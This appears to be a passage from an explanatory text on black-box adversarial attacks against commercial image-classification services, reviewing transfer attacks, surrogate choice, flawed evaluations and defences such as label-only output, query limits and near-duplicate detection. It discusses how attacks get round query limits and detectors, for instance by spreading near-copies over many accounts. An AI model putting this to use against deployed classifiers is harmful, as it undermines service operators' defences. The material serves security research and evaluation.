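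Errors that the services make without any attack also inflate the rates, especially for Google. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so its perturbations should rarely affect another model. Yet the regression puts DeepFool's misclassification rate at about 18% on Google, compared with about 2% on AWS and Aliyun. Google probably failed to return an acceptable label for many of these pictures before anyone altered them. Mao and colleagues advise against using their results to rank the services, because the rates depend on the chosen classes and the hand-made lists of labels.

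### Where laboratory findings did not carry over

Some findings from earlier experiments held on the commercial services. Single-step attacks transferred better than their iterated versions, for example, and FGSM led PGD by 7 percentage points in object classification. But several common rules for choosing a surrogate or an attack did not hold:

- **Simpler surrogates are better.** Demontis and colleagues had found this with small models. On the commercial services, VGG-16 beat both the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 and the deeper VGG-19 by about 8 percentage points, while the depth of a ResNet made no clear difference in object classification.
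- **One architecture is best.** An earlier study by Su and colleagues had found that perturbations made on VGG networks transferred widely and most others did not. No architecture dominated on the services.
- **A more accurate surrogate is better.** Pretraining made surrogates about five points more accurate. In object classification it raised the rate at which services returned the surrogate's wrong class by 2 points, but lowered the misclassification rate by nearly as much.
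- **A larger margin between scores is better.** In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker can demand that the wrong class lead by a certain number of logits. A larger lead did not reliably help on the services. What did predict success was a larger lead in probability.

Logits have no fixed scale, so a large logit lead can mean little. If the surrogate already gives the wrong class a 99.9% probability, doubling that class's logit lead can raise the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

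Adversarially trained surrogates also gave little benefit. They raised misclassification by about one percentage point in object classification and lowered attack success in gender classification. Zhang and colleagues and Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains. The surrogates' small training sets or the type of adversarial training may explain the difference.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the services and the attacks have changed since 2022, and Mao and colleagues did not test momentum, variance tuning or trained generators. Their most useful lesson for later studies is that a test on a commercial service should include unaltered images and random noise of the same size as the attack.

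### Unrealistic assumptions in evaluations

Many laboratory attacks assume data and access that a real attacker wouldn't have. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can send queries, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data matches the target's. They found almost no research on two of the most realistic situations.

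An attacker may have plenty of images, but from a different source than the target's training data. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for instance, can easily download ImageNet but not the hospital's scans. Most studies, including the AdvGAN paper by Xiao and colleagues, instead give the attacker data from the same distribution as the target's, or a public model trained on such data. Xiao and colleagues say their attacker has no prior knowledge of the training data because the surrogate's images do not overlap with it. But different images from the same dataset still share classes, format and style, and Suya and colleagues would classify this as complete overlap.

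The other neglected situation is a service that returns scores for only the most likely classes, as many commercial services do. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for it. They adapted Square Attack to targets that return one label and its confidence, and allowed 100,000 queries per image for targeted attacks. Their version beat the existing attack, with a success rate of over 30%, but mostly did worse than a hard-label attack that ignored the confidence. Since more information can't make the task harder, the result shows that these attacks are immature rather than that such services are safe.

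Papers also compare attackers with unequal resources. One study had reported that ODS-RGF, which searches for a perturbation with the help of four surrogates, needs fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest possible way. They first tried perturbations made on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images that had not transferred:

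| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The combined attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. AdvGAN's comparison with FGSM on defended networks has the same flaw.

Researchers also often stop every attack after the same number of steps, although attackers care about time and success. When Suya and colleagues let one targeted transfer attack run beyond 40 steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. It still finished before a slower attack had completed 40 steps.

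Real attackers can't easily tell when to stop. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates continued to improve. Reporting the best step therefore uses information that an attacker who can't query the target lacks. So does testing a generator on the target to decide when to stop training it.

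Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks in harder settings, such as targeted attacks, smaller perturbations and robust targets. Nearly all attacks succeed against ordinary targets when the limit on perturbation size is generous, but against an adversarially trained target, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues also acknowledge that classifying photographs is not a security-critical task, and that there is little evidence that the best attacks on image classifiers would also be the best against malware detectors.

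### What a defender gains by returning less

A service can make attacks harder by returning only labels. In Suya and colleagues' comparison, the best attack with full scores succeeded almost every time within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images. Returning only labels protects less against surrogates, since Papernot and colleagues built effective ones from labels alone. Jagielski and colleagues found that returning only the top few scores does even less to stop someone copying the model.

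Withholding confidence scores also makes a service less useful to honest users, who can use them to discard doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Mao and colleagues needed score thresholds just to interpret the output of the four services. Returning only the top label can also remove the useful answer. For the baseball photograph, AWS would have returned only "sports".

Limiting queries slows down different attacks to very different degrees. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day:

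- Square Attack, at 2,317 queries per image, needs more than two days for each image.
- Square Attack after a transfer attempt, at 117 queries, perturbs about eight images a day.
- Dynamic distillation, at the 110,000 queries of the earlier example, takes 110 days, but the generator can then perturb any number of images without further queries.

An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the distillation in little more than a day. An honest customer with 50,000 photographs to label would have to wait 50 days, unless the service makes exceptions for large customers, and an attacker could request one too. A service can't enforce query limits when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model inside a secure enclave, which hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries.

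A service could instead compare each query with recent ones and block an account after, say, 50 near-copies of one picture. This would stop Square Attack on most images, because direct attacks send hundreds or thousands of near-copies. It would miss dynamic distillation in the earlier example, where the attacker sends only 11 versions of each image, the original and ten with different perturbations. Attacks that generate their own images to use as queries, or that spread near-copies over many accounts, would be even harder to detect.

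Such a detector would also flag legitimate uses. A security camera that submits one frame per second sends 3,600 near-copies an hour, and photographers often upload several shots of the same scene. To compare queries, the service must keep the images or a compact record of them, which some customers may not accept for medical or private pictures. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let through the attacks that need the fewest queries.

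None of these measures stops an attacker from making a perturbed image on a public model and submitting it once. They do prevent the attacker from testing the image first, so the attacker has a single attempt and cannot know whether it will work, as Katzir and Elovici describe. To make that attempt less likely to succeed, the defender has to make the classifier more robust. Adversarial training can do that, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on ordinary images.
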